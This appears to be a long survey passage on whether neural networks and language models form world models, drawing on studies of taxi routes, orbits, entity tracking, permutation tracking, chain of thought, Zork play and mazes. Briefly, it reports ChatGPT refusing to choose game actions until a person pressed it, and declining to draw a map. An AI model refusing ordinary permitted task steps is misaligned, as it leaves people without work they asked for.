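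Beckmann and colleagues found a direction in the activations for each intersection, and could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn led to the destination in at least one trial. To test streets, they inserted an intersection's direction, fed in a move and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct neighbour ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. They call the map "highly faithful", which fits the intersections better than the streets.

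The network also encodes the compass bearing from the taxi to its destination. With this bearing removed, the network still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations. Making legal turns and reaching the destination depend on partly separate mechanisms, so performance on one is weak evidence of performance on the other.

The failures occur because the 4,516 intersection directions lie mostly within a 244-dimensional part of the activations, so many of them overlap. The signal for the current intersection weakens when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, which was true of 0.1% of positions in training and 5.4% in the rides used to reconstruct the map. Noise can then make a different intersection the most active, and the network may predict a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. When Beckmann and colleagues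 removed the noise, the probability on illegal moves fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure. Many mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar activation directions.

The researchers also looked at 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The activations encoded the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed. The errors arose later, during the continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, lengthening the continuations, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. So a network can score low because the rest of the ride is hard, even if its activations correctly encode that two routes end in the same place.

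This is strong evidence against reading the reconstructed map as a picture of what the network contains. The detour results still stand, because a network that loses track of its position will get lost even with a good map. The evidence also comes from the network that was already nearly perfect at telling intersections apart, so we can't assume it applies to the two that collapsed after a few detours. Coherence is a demanding criterion because a network must both have a good map and keep track of its position on it.

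The training method may partly explain the incoherent map. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that attention lets a transformer look back at any earlier token, so next-token training doesn't push the network to compress the past into a summary such as "at this intersection, going to that one". They also train the network to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next token. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several tokens ahead improved compression on the shortest-paths data, and that a further change to the training made it more robust to detours. However, that detour test forced only 1% of turns, compared with 75% in the original study.

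### From orbits to forces

The Othello and orbit tests in the 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues are based on the idea that a network that has learned the state of a world should be able to extrapolate sensibly from a few examples of a new quantity that depends on that state.

The orbit network, a transformer with 109 million parameters, learned from 10 million simulated solar systems. The researchers then built 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples of a simple function of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared its extrapolations with those of an "oracle" that received the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

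The nonsensical laws of gravity came from training the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, one of which, $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, does not contain the distance $r$. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbour method that was given the true state, so the examples were sufficient for a system that represented the state.

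In their simplest test world, which is closer to the taxi rides, an agent moves left or right along a line of five positions. The transformer's most probable move was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for treating move sequences that lead to the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM, an older design that has to carry a summary of the past from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. These results fit Teoh and colleagues' explanation.

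The researchers also tried three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five solar systems. The models had to fill in missing force values from ten examples per system, and most of their answers were poor. This is weak evidence, because the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and newer models have replaced all three.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure to how the original network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring positions. The network learned the geometry only roughly, and a network can't learn an inverse-square law without accurate distances. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make predictions stable. With a context of 100 positions, the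 network encoded the parameters of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With a context of only two positions, the $R^2$ for the forces rose to 0.999.

Two positions are enough to predict the next one from Newton's laws but give little help in fitting an ellipse, so the short context pushes the network towards computing forces. The longer context gave more accurate predictions, however, because fitting ellipses is the better method for predicting orbits, and the network learned to do it. The task was also easier than the original one, because all the simulated planets orbited a sun of the same strength and the force depended on position alone, whereas Vafa and colleagues also varied the masses.

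### When an agent must have a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This seems to conflict with the taxi result. They use "world model" in the narrow reinforcement-learning sense of an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$.

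The theorem makes several assumptions about the environment. It has finitely many states, the agent can see the current state in full, the transition probabilities never change, every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then the study, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. Finally, the agent must be competent. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Under these conditions, one can compute estimates from the agent's choices with an error of at most

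$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with a probability of one half and $n = 51$, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent and at most 0.2 for an agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate. Competence over long sequences of sub-goals therefore matters more than a high success rate.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices between incompatible goals. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it with some unknown probability. The agent must choose between two goals for its next ten pushes: having the door open at most $k$ times, or having it open more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. If it switches from the second goal to the first when $k$ reaches about 7, the door opens roughly 70% of the time. Longer sequences of pushes make this estimate more precise, which is why the error shrinks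 as $n$ grows.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings or act partly at random, though randomness makes the recovered model less accurate.

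The taxi networks don't contradict the theorem because they don't meet its conditions. "Eventually reach this address" is a single sub-goal, so its depth is 1, and the error bound is informative only for depths above 1. Nobody trained the networks on deeper goals, such as visiting one address and then another. The theorem also requires competence across the whole range of goals, and the shortest-paths network is competent only on undisturbed trips. It seldom produced a valid route once one turn in ten was forced. In a city where each turn leads to one definite place, every $P$ is 0 or 1 and the bound becomes zero, so an agent that met the conditions in Manhattan would determine the street map exactly. The theorem would lead one to expect systems without such a map to be fragile, as these networks are.

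The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent with a good world model will achieve its goals. Richens and colleagues note that such an agent may still fail, for example because it plans badly, and their method might then miss the model. The random-walk network may be an example, with a largely correct map but unreliable tracking of its position. Even when its conditions hold, the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment, not that the agent stores that information as anything like a map or uses it to plan.

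## Tracking moved objects: what a model can do with and without written steps

The random-walk taxi network failed mostly because it lost track of its position on long rides, even though its map was largely correct. Researchers test this kind of tracking in ordinary language models by describing some objects and how they are moved, then asking where they are now. They call this entity tracking, which is state tracking in plain sentences.

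### Objects in boxes

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, generated 2,200 scenarios. Each begins with seven boxes that hold up to three objects apiece, followed by twelve operations that put an object into a box, take one out or move one to another box. The model then has to complete a sentence about what a box contains, as in this much shorter example: "The book is in Box 1, the apple is in Box 2. Move the book from Box 1 to Box 2. Box 2 contains". Its answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and no others.

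Many of these questions are easy because each operation changes at most two boxes. Kim and Schuster showed how much this can distort a result by reanalysing an earlier study, in which a probe read the contents of beakers from a network's activations with 75% to 76% accuracy. In 87.6% of the cases, the beaker had kept its original contents or ended up empty. In the remaining cases, the probe was right only 3.1% of the time. For their own task, Kim and Schuster therefore reported accuracy by the number of operations that had affected the box. They also compared the models with a baseline that guesses among the objects mentioned in the same clauses as the box.

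GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated a box's original contents. GPT-3.5 was the only model to beat the baseline consistently, and it still got more than a quarter of the answers right after seven operations on the same box. Among six versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the ones trained on large amounts of code did better, with or without further training on human feedback. Kim and Schuster suggest this is because writing correct code requires keeping track of variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the comparison to the Llama 2, DeepSeek and Gemma families and again found a benefit from training on code.

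Tests that use numbered boxes may make tracking unusually hard. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) used naturalistic stories and found that models with fewer than a billion parameters could track entities better than human readers. Earlier studies had suggested that this took at least seven billion parameters and training on a great deal of code. The early failures were therefore partly due to the test format. People were far from perfect on the stories, though, so beating them doesn't imply near-perfect tracking.

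### How a model finds what is in a box

A model can solve the standard boxes task without keeping a record of all seven boxes. Every operation names the object it affects, so to locate an apple, for example, the model needs only the last operation that mentions it and can ignore earlier moves.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, two older models with public weights, track objects internally. They trained linear probes on CodeLlama's activations at the last word before the answer. Probes for whether an object was in the box being asked about reached nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%). Probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%). The model seems to collect the relevant information once the question has specified a box, whereas Othello-GPT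 encodes the whole board after every move.

A failed linear probe is weak evidence by itself, as the black and white labels for Othello showed. Tang and colleagues' stronger evidence is a mechanism that predicted mistakes nobody had tested for. When a sentence removes the jar from Box 2, the model marks the word "jar" with what they call a remove tag, which later makes "jar" a less likely answer. Erasing the tag at that word brought the jar back into the model's answers, but erasing the matching signal at the box number had no effect. The model records only that the jar is gone, when it should also record which box the jar was removed from. This makes no difference in the original task because there is only one of each object.

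Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 sentences for each of three situations where it does matter. The table shows how often each model wrongly dropped the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the text removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

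The test in the top row is slightly unfair because the instruction is impossible, and a human reader might assume it was a mistake. The test with two pills is fairer, and erasing the tag there restored the missing pill in about three-quarters of the failures. The larger model handled the peach almost perfectly, so this weakness may not carry over to better models. Still, a model can answer the standard questions correctly with a method that would fail in a real kitchen with two identical jars.

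### Five cups and six swaps

A harder task refers to places instead of objects. Five cups, A to E, start in positions 1 to 5, and someone swaps the cups in these positions: 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 2, 4 and 5, then 2 and 5 again. Which cup is now in position 2? The swaps are described only by position, so looking for the last mention of a cup doesn't help. The last swap moved whatever was in position 5 into position 2, and what was in position 5 depends on the swap before it, and so on back to the start.

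Kim and Schuster tested something similar by adding the operation "Move the contents of Box N to Box M". Three such moves can swap the contents of two boxes if a third is empty, so this version can reproduce the cup problem. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly towards the baseline as the number of operations grew. T5, a smaller model, was nearly perfect on the standard task after training on it, but made mistakes on this version even after training on the new operation.

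If a model must answer the cup question immediately, with a single token, it has one pass through its layers to combine the six swaps. It can merge two neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, so it doesn't have to take them one by one. The first two swaps together turn ABCDE into CEADB. Merging the swaps in pairs leaves three rearrangements, another round leaves two, and a third leaves one, which turns ABCDE into EADBC. The answer is A. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one round, so 64 swaps take six rounds and 1,000 take ten. But a network has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough sequence will need more rounds than the network can carry out.

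### Why five items are harder than three

A cleverer method might get by with a fixed number of rounds however long the sequence. Complexity theorists study this question by treating a single pass through a transformer as a circuit made of simple gates. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, describe the relevant class, TC<sup>0</sup>. It contains the problems that circuits can solve under the following conditions:

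- The number of gates between input and output stays constant as the input grows.
- The total number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.
- Each gate can take any number of inputs and computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote.

These circuits are shallow but can be very wide, and majority gates make them good at counting. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such circuits can simulate a single pass of any fixed transformer, assuming the number of digits in its calculations grows only logarithmically with input length. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

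Counting is enough to track three cups. If the cups sit at the corners of a triangle, every rearrangement is a turn of the triangle, possibly combined with a flip. The final arrangement depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even and on the sum of the turns, where a turn is subtracted if an odd number of flips came before it. TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can compute both for any number of rearrangements.

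Rearrangements of five items don't break down into counts in this way. Composing a sequence of them is a problem in the class NC<sup>1</sup>, whose circuits can grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Merging the rearrangements in pairs requires this extra depth. The problem is among the hardest in NC<sup>1</sup>, because every other problem in the class can be translated into it. So if TC<sup>0</sup> circuits could compose arbitrarily long sequences of these rearrangements, TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> would be the same class. Complexity theorists generally believe they are different, but nobody has proved it.

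The limit is therefore conditional, and it applies to sequences of unbounded length. It doesn't rule out a transformer that handles six or even a hundred swaps in one pass.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined what trained networks do within that limit. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million generated sequences of 100 permutations, for both three and five items, to give the arrangement after every step. To see how the networks combined the steps, they changed the first permutation in a sequence so that the final answer changed, then restored the original activations for the beginning of the sequence, one layer at a time. The length they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially from layer to layer, as expected if each layer merged neighbouring blocks. Probes for the current arrangement became more accurate in the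 same pattern.

Some of the networks used only the merging method. Others first worked out whether the permutations so far amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then used merging to find the correct one among those left. Li and colleagues found no network that simulated the steps one at a time. Both kinds of network were almost perfect up to roughly the length they had trained on and then failed abruptly, though those that used only merging usually stayed accurate on longer sequences.

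This is better evidence of real state tracking than the boxes results, but it comes from networks trained only on permutations in the final part of their training, with the right answer supplied after every step. Tang and colleagues looked for step-by-step updating across layers in CodeLlama and didn't find it. They suspect that a model has little need to learn anything more elaborate when sentences name the moved object.

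### Writing the arrangement after each swap

Now let the model write down the cups after every swap before it answers.

| Swap | Cups in positions 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
| 4 and 5 | E C D B A |
| 2 and 5 | E A D B C |

To write each line, the model needs only the previous line and one swap. It copies three letters and exchanges two. Each line takes the same amount of work, whether it's the sixth swap or the six-thousandth, so a fixed number of layers can be enough. The written tokens carry the result of one pass into the next, and the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the answer.

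*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines which problems transformers can solve when they write intermediate steps. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the main result. If the number of steps can be polynomial in the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Composing *n* permutations takes only about *n* steps, so it is well within P.

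He and colleagues asked what a model that already reasons in writing can do if the writing is removed. They prove that replacing the chain of thought with anything that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler tokens or a repeat of the question, limits the model to what a shallow circuit can compute. On long sequences of five-item permutations, such a model can only guess. Filler tokens would give the model just as many extra passes, so the benefit of the chain of thought comes from what its tokens record.

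Their experiments support this. They trained small transformers, most with four layers, on sequences of 8 to 128 permutations. The hardest version had 60 possible results, the arrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. Networks that wrote the running result after each permutation solved every length. When He and colleagues erased that record just before the answer, accuracy fell to one in 60. Networks trained without written steps solved the task only up to a certain length, which was greater for networks with more layers. Writing fewer steps than there were permutations wasn't enough to solve the task.

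On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the whole chain. This is weaker evidence than the permutation results, because nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on those benchmarks. Some of the loss may occur only because the models are used to answering from a finished chain.

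None of this requires the chain to be honest or even readable. It only has to carry information that the answer depends on.

Written steps may also help by restating what each box contains. Tang and colleagues found that the signal linking a removed object to its box weakens as more operations follow. With a fresh list of contents, the model would have to preserve that signal across fewer operations.

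### Memory outside the context

A chain of thought still has to fit in the context. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic model that reads text up to a fixed length is equivalent to a finite automaton, the kind of machine Vafa and colleagues used to describe Manhattan. It can receive only finitely many inputs, so it can distinguish only finitely many situations. That number is enormous for a modern model, but some computations need unlimited storage.

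Schuurmans removed this limit by connecting a model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to a memory that software could read and rewrite between calls. With a fixed set of prompts and no change to the model's weights, the combination exactly simulated a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. For the cups, the memory could hold five entries. On each call, the software would give the model one swap and the two entries it affects, then save the two entries the model returned. Even after a million swaps, the context would be only a few words long. An agent's saved notes, table or graph can serve the same purpose.

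The software that passes information between the model and the memory does some of the processing, so it is debatable how much credit the model deserves for the 2023 result. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) raises this objection and argues that ordinary token-by-token generation is enough for universality, without an external memory. It grants that such additions have practical benefits.

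### From what is possible to what models do

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. For example, a transformer with a fixed number of layers could in theory track three items over a sequence of any length. The networks that Li and colleagues trained on three items merged blocks instead, and failed on sequences much longer than those in training.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares theory and practice in current models. Its benchmark, StateBench, has four levels of difficulty, which correspond to things a program can do with a variable:

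- **Set it once:** `let x = 4`
- **Overwrite it with a new value:** `x = 4`, later `x = 2`
- **Change it using its own value:** `x = x + 5`, wrapping round at some maximum
- **Swap it with another variable:** `x, y = y, x`

The problems contain up to 64,000 assignments and come in six formats, including code, spreadsheet cells and people moving between rooms. The researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in September 2026. The models did well on the first two levels. On self-referential changes and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance at lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, or probably several hundred to a few thousand assignments.

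The fixed-depth limit can't fully explain this. The same paper proves that an idealised transformer can solve every problem at the third level, of any length, in a single pass, yet current models failed at that level. The limit wouldn't apply to swaps either if the models could write intermediate steps. The researchers don't specify how much reasoning they allowed or whether the models had tools, so it is unclear whether the models tried to track thousands of changes without writing them down, or wrote them down and made mistakes. Either way, the result gives no evidence of how the models would do with a program that stores the variables.

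The format of a problem also affects performance, which the theory doesn't predict. Smaller open models in the same study did much better when the assignments looked like a familiar memory test than when the same assignments were spreadsheet instructions.

Written steps can also carry an error forward, because the model works out each line from the one before. Suppose that after the third swap it writes C E D B A instead of C E D A B. Even if it makes the remaining swaps correctly, it will end with E B D A C and answer B. Checking that every line contains each cup exactly once wouldn't reveal the mistake.

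If a model gets each line right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent and never cancel out, the chance that the last line is right after $n$ swaps is

$$p^n.$$

If a model writes each line with 99% accuracy, its chance of getting every line right is 94% after six swaps but only 37% after 100. To be right nine times out of ten after 1,000 swaps, it can make no more than about one mistake per 10,000 lines. A few lines of code could carry out the swaps without copying errors, so the model would only have to translate the description into swaps correctly.

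## Zork and grid mazes: building a map from text alone

The box and cup problems state the starting arrangement and every change to it. In a text adventure game, each move reveals only one place and some of its exits, and the player has to join these pieces into a map. More recently, researchers have built mazes and grids that pose the same task, to control what a model sees.

Zork is the best known of these games. Programmers at MIT released it in 1977, and the company Infocom later sold it in three parts. In the first part, Zork I, the player types commands such as "go north" or "open mailbox", and the program replies with a description of the new room or the result of the action. The aim is to collect treasures from an underground empire and put them in a trophy case in a white house. The maximum score is 350 points.

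### Seventy steps of a walkthrough

In *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?*, Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether ChatGPT could learn the layout of Zork I from a walkthrough, a list of commands that solves the game. They typed in the first 70 steps one at a time, with the game's replies, and asked ChatGPT to remember where the locations were relative to each other. In one set of questions, they asked where one or two moves from a given location would lead. In the other, they asked for a route between two locations. They checked the answers against a map they had drawn from the same 70 steps.

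"Seen" questions followed moves from the walkthrough, and "unseen" questions reversed them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | Steps | Seen | Unseen | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where do these moves lead? | One | 75.0 | 29.1 | 55.4 |
| | Two | 50.0 | 10.0 | 31.3 |
| | All | 62.1 | 18.5 | 42.5 |
| Which moves lead from here to there? | One | 65.6 | 45.0 | 57.7 |
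| | Two | 38.7 | 3.8 | 22.8 |
| | All | 52.4 | 21.7 | 39.4 |

Random guessing would find a two-step route about 1% of the time, since each step has ten possible directions. The 3.8% is very rough, because the published percentages are consistent with one correct answer out of 26.

If ChatGPT answered two-step destination questions one move at a time, with independent errors, it would get 56% (0.75²) of the seen questions right and 8% (0.291²) of the unseen ones. It actually scored 50% and 10%, so two steps were about as hard as one step done twice. The same calculation predicts 20% for unseen route questions, but ChatGPT scored 3.8%. A route question doesn't name the room in between, so ChatGPT had to search for it.

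Some of ChatGPT's answers could not come from a single map. It correctly said that the Troll Room is north of the Cellar. But when asked how to get from the Cellar to the Gallery, it said to go north to a room called East of Chasm and then east. The correct route is south and then east. East of Chasm was a sensible room to pass through, but the answer put a second room north of the Cellar. Vafa and colleagues measured the same kind of incoherence in the taxi networks.

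### Did ChatGPT lack a map?

Tsai and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT "hasn't learned a world model" and relied on superficial memorisation. Their main evidence is the gap between seen and unseen questions, since someone with a map can usually read a path in both directions.

But in Zork, passages do not always reverse. Going south from the west side of the white house leads to its south side, but from there the house blocks the way north. Room descriptions mention some exits, such as the kitchen window to the east, but even a careful reader could not always be sure where a reversed move would lead. Some of the errors may therefore come from questions that the text did not settle. A fairer test would have asked only about reversals that the descriptions confirm, and given human readers the same 70 steps and questions.

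The descriptions of the first rooms may also have dropped out of ChatGPT's context before the questions began. In early 2023 it could read only a few thousand tokens at a time, and the conversation contained its own reply to each step as well as the game's descriptions.

Tsai and colleagues also made little effort to draw out what ChatGPT could do. When they asked it to draw a map, it answered that it could not create a visual one, and they continued without asking for a written list of rooms and exits. They did not ask it to work out a route in steps either, although it could have written down the intermediate result of a two-step route.

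The experiment therefore shows that this early model did not produce a coherent map when it had to answer directly, but not that it couldn't have built one. It is even weaker evidence about later models. Some of the correct answers may also have come from training rather than the walkthrough, because ChatGPT had already read about Zork. But it remembered the game poorly. When asked to recite a walkthrough, it said there was a brass lantern in the mailbox, which actually holds only a leaflet.

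### Playing for points

Later studies mostly let the models play and measured how far they got. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) ran 34 models on 122 text games, 54 of them written for human players, with a limit of 100 steps per game. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) used 25 Infocom games and allowed 500 steps. The models in *TextQuests* had the full history in context and could return to any earlier position. Each played once with the official hint booklets and once without. Progress was measured by the milestones needed to finish each game instead of by points, because the games often award points for exploring and not for getting closer to the end.

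*Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models on Zork I for up to 500 moves, with either a short instruction or a long prompt based on the game's manual. Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* reports single runs in which the models received the manual, a map and a guide to winning.

| Test | Model with the best result | Help | Result |
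|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, 54 human-written games | Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | None | 13.4% of points |
| Phan and colleagues, 25 games | GPT-5 | None | 37.8% of milestones |
| Phan and colleagues, 25 games | GPT-5 | Hint booklets | 70.0% of milestones |
| Gerrits, Zork I | Claude Opus 4.5 | None or manual | About 75 of 350 points |
| Affine Layer, Zork I | o3-pro | Manual, map and guide | 222 of 350 points |

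These figures don't form a trend, since the games, step limits and scoring all differ, and developers have since released newer models. The first result also comes from a single run. Affine Layer lists a later model, gpt-5.4-pro, with only 15 points in its table, but describes it in the text as the best so far and says it almost finished the game. We can't use that run because we don't know which is right.

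Comparing results with and without help within a single study is more informative. GPT-5's progress nearly doubled with the hint booklets, although it still had to track rooms and objects in the same way, so much of what it lacked without them must have been the solutions to puzzles. The manual made no visible difference in Gerrits's test, probably because it covers commands and general advice, which the models may well have known already. Extended thinking did not help Claude Opus 4.5 either. But with only five runs per setting, Gerrits could have detected only large differences. The paper also reports 40 runs in total, while six model set-ups with two prompts and five runs each would make 60.

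o3-pro was given a map, so its result doesn't show that it can build one. A person with the same material scored all 350 points in 360 actions, while o3-pro reached 222 in 348. According to Affine Layer, most of the other models could not recover once something had gone wrong. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the guide closely but had picked up a leaflet at the start, and the extra item kept it from climbing a chimney later. When the guide told it to drop the leaflet, it scored 98 points, the highest score of any model on the page at that time.

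### Mistakes about the map and other mistakes

A player with a perfect map can still score badly. Tsai and colleagues also had ChatGPT play the game in the 2023 study, and it scored 10 points. Reminding it of its earlier actions raised the score to 15. When a person also pressed it to choose an action whenever it refused, it reached 40 points within 45 steps, slightly more than the best earlier system, which had trained on thousands of games of Zork. Neither kind of help included any information about the layout.

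Some failures are about goals. Tsai and colleagues asked ChatGPT after each of 70 steps what it wanted to achieve next, and judged only 17 of the answers good. For instance, it proposed climbing back up a cliff just after climbing down. Claude Opus 4.5 made a subtler mistake in Gerrits's test when it dropped the objects it had collected so that it could climb a chimney, and then arrived at the trophy case with no treasure to put in it.

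Other errors involve memory. Models in Phan and colleagues' test misidentified the room where they had left a matchbook, and in Gerrits's test ChatGPT 5.2 kept going back to a mailbox it had already emptied. Phan and colleagues found that such errors became more common as the history grew, sometimes beyond 100,000 tokens, and that the models increasingly repeated old actions instead of making new plans.

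Poor exploration is a separate problem that occurs even when there is nothing to map. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that language models consistently did worse than simple programs that try various options first and then concentrate on the best one. In a search for the highest point of a hidden landscape, Qwen2.5-7B often settled near a minor peak early and spent most of its remaining attempts there.

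The clearest mapping failure comes from another Infocom game, Wishbringer. Most of the models Phan and colleagues tested struggled to get back down a cliff they had climbed, even though they only had to reverse the directions in their own history. This is stronger evidence than Tsai and colleagues' reversed questions because the route down really was the reverse of the route up, and the models still had the whole history in context.

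Even so, it can be hard to tell mapping failures from other kinds. Cui and colleagues point out that an agent that fails to reach a room may have planned a bad route, or may have overlooked that two places aren't connected. They also tested models on a version of Simon Says that has no map. The model gets a list of actions at the start and has to repeat them in order. Scores on it correlated strongly with performance on the other games ($r = 0.83$), so the ability to follow instructions over many steps probably accounts for much of the difference between models.

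Observers can also mistake good mapping for bad. Part of Zork I is a maze of rooms with identical descriptions, and Claude dropped objects there to mark its path. The objects let it tell a room it had already visited from a new one. Gerrits considers them redundant because the model could retrace its steps from the conversation, but the conversation records only the moves and the identical descriptions, which aren't enough to tell whether a room is new. Claude's mistake was to leave behind its lantern, which it later needed in the dark.

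### The same maze in two formats

In a maze test, researchers can give the model the complete layout and a clear goal, which removes most of these other causes of failure. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave four models mazes from 5×5 to 9×9 cells, 50 of each size, and asked for a path between opposite corners. They wrote each maze either as a list of connected cells or as a grid of characters. Here is a small example of the grid format:

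```
S . #
# . .
# # E
```

With coordinates that give the row and then the column, starting from zero, the same maze as a list is:

```
(0,0) <--> (0,1)
(0,1) <--> (1,1)
(1,1) <--> (1,2)
(1,2) <--> (2,2)
```

The list includes every connection, but in the grid the model has to work out which characters are directly above or below each other, even though they are far apart in the sequence of tokens it reads.

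Li and colleagues used three prompts. The basic one asked only for the path, a chain-of-thought prompt told the model to analyse the maze first, and a third asked for the path and then an explanation. The table gives the percentage of 5×5 mazes solved from each format, with the list first and the grid second.

| Model | Basic prompt | Reasoning first | Path first, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
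| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 / 34 | 86 / 34 | 78 / 30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 / 32 | 30 / 32 | 16 / 38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 78 / 26 | 74 / 32 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 / 16 | 74 / 30 | 80 / 12 |

When they reasoned before answering, three of the models solved at least 74% of the mazes when given them as lists but no more than 34% when given them as grids. Their scores also fell as the mazes grew. On 9×9 mazes written as lists, Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped to 42% and the other two to 24%.

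Li and colleagues infer that the models use format-specific methods and have no robust spatial world model. That conclusion is too strong, because the list gives the model the maze's graph directly, while the grid requires the model to work it out. A model could therefore have a good general method for finding routes and still fail on the grids because it misreads them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and that the models may encode spatial structure without using it consistently.

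Three models did almost as well or better when the prompt had them give the path first and explain it afterwards, although writing out the reasoning first should help here for the same reason as in the cup problem. An explanation written after the answer cannot help a model find it. These models may have reasoned before answering anyway, or the longer prompts may have made the task clearer.

Some of the scores look like artefacts of the test. With the basic prompt and the list format, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none of the 5×5 mazes but 28% of the harder 6×6 ones, and adding three or five worked examples to the prompt changed neither figure. Li and colleagues also counted a path as correct only if it exactly matched a stored solution, although the mazes had loops and more than one workable route. The absolute scores are therefore unreliable, but the contrast between formats is large enough that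 it probably reflects a real difference, at least for these small, inexpensive models.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues asked models four questions about distances in the same maze, the last a repeat of the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini usually recalculated the repeated answer from scratch, while Claude Haiku 4.5 often referred back to its earlier analysis. Li and colleagues treat recalculation as a sign that models don't accumulate spatial knowledge. But recalculating was reasonable because the maze was still in the prompt, and it kept accuracy high.

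### Seeing a room from another position

People can use a mental map to imagine how a place looks from somewhere else. In the four-room house, someone standing in the study facing south has the living room ahead and the pantry on the left. Working this out requires converting "east" into "left", and the answer changes if the person turns round.

Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, included such questions in a benchmark based on 100 computer-generated homes. They described the homes in eight languages and tested 13 models at six levels of difficulty:

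- **Levels 0 to 2** ask for facts about single objects, relations between neighbouring objects and arrangements of several objects.
- **Level 3** asks about directions from a particular viewpoint.
- **Level 4** asks what has changed after one or more actions.
- **Level 5** asks the model to write out the scene as a graph of objects and relations.

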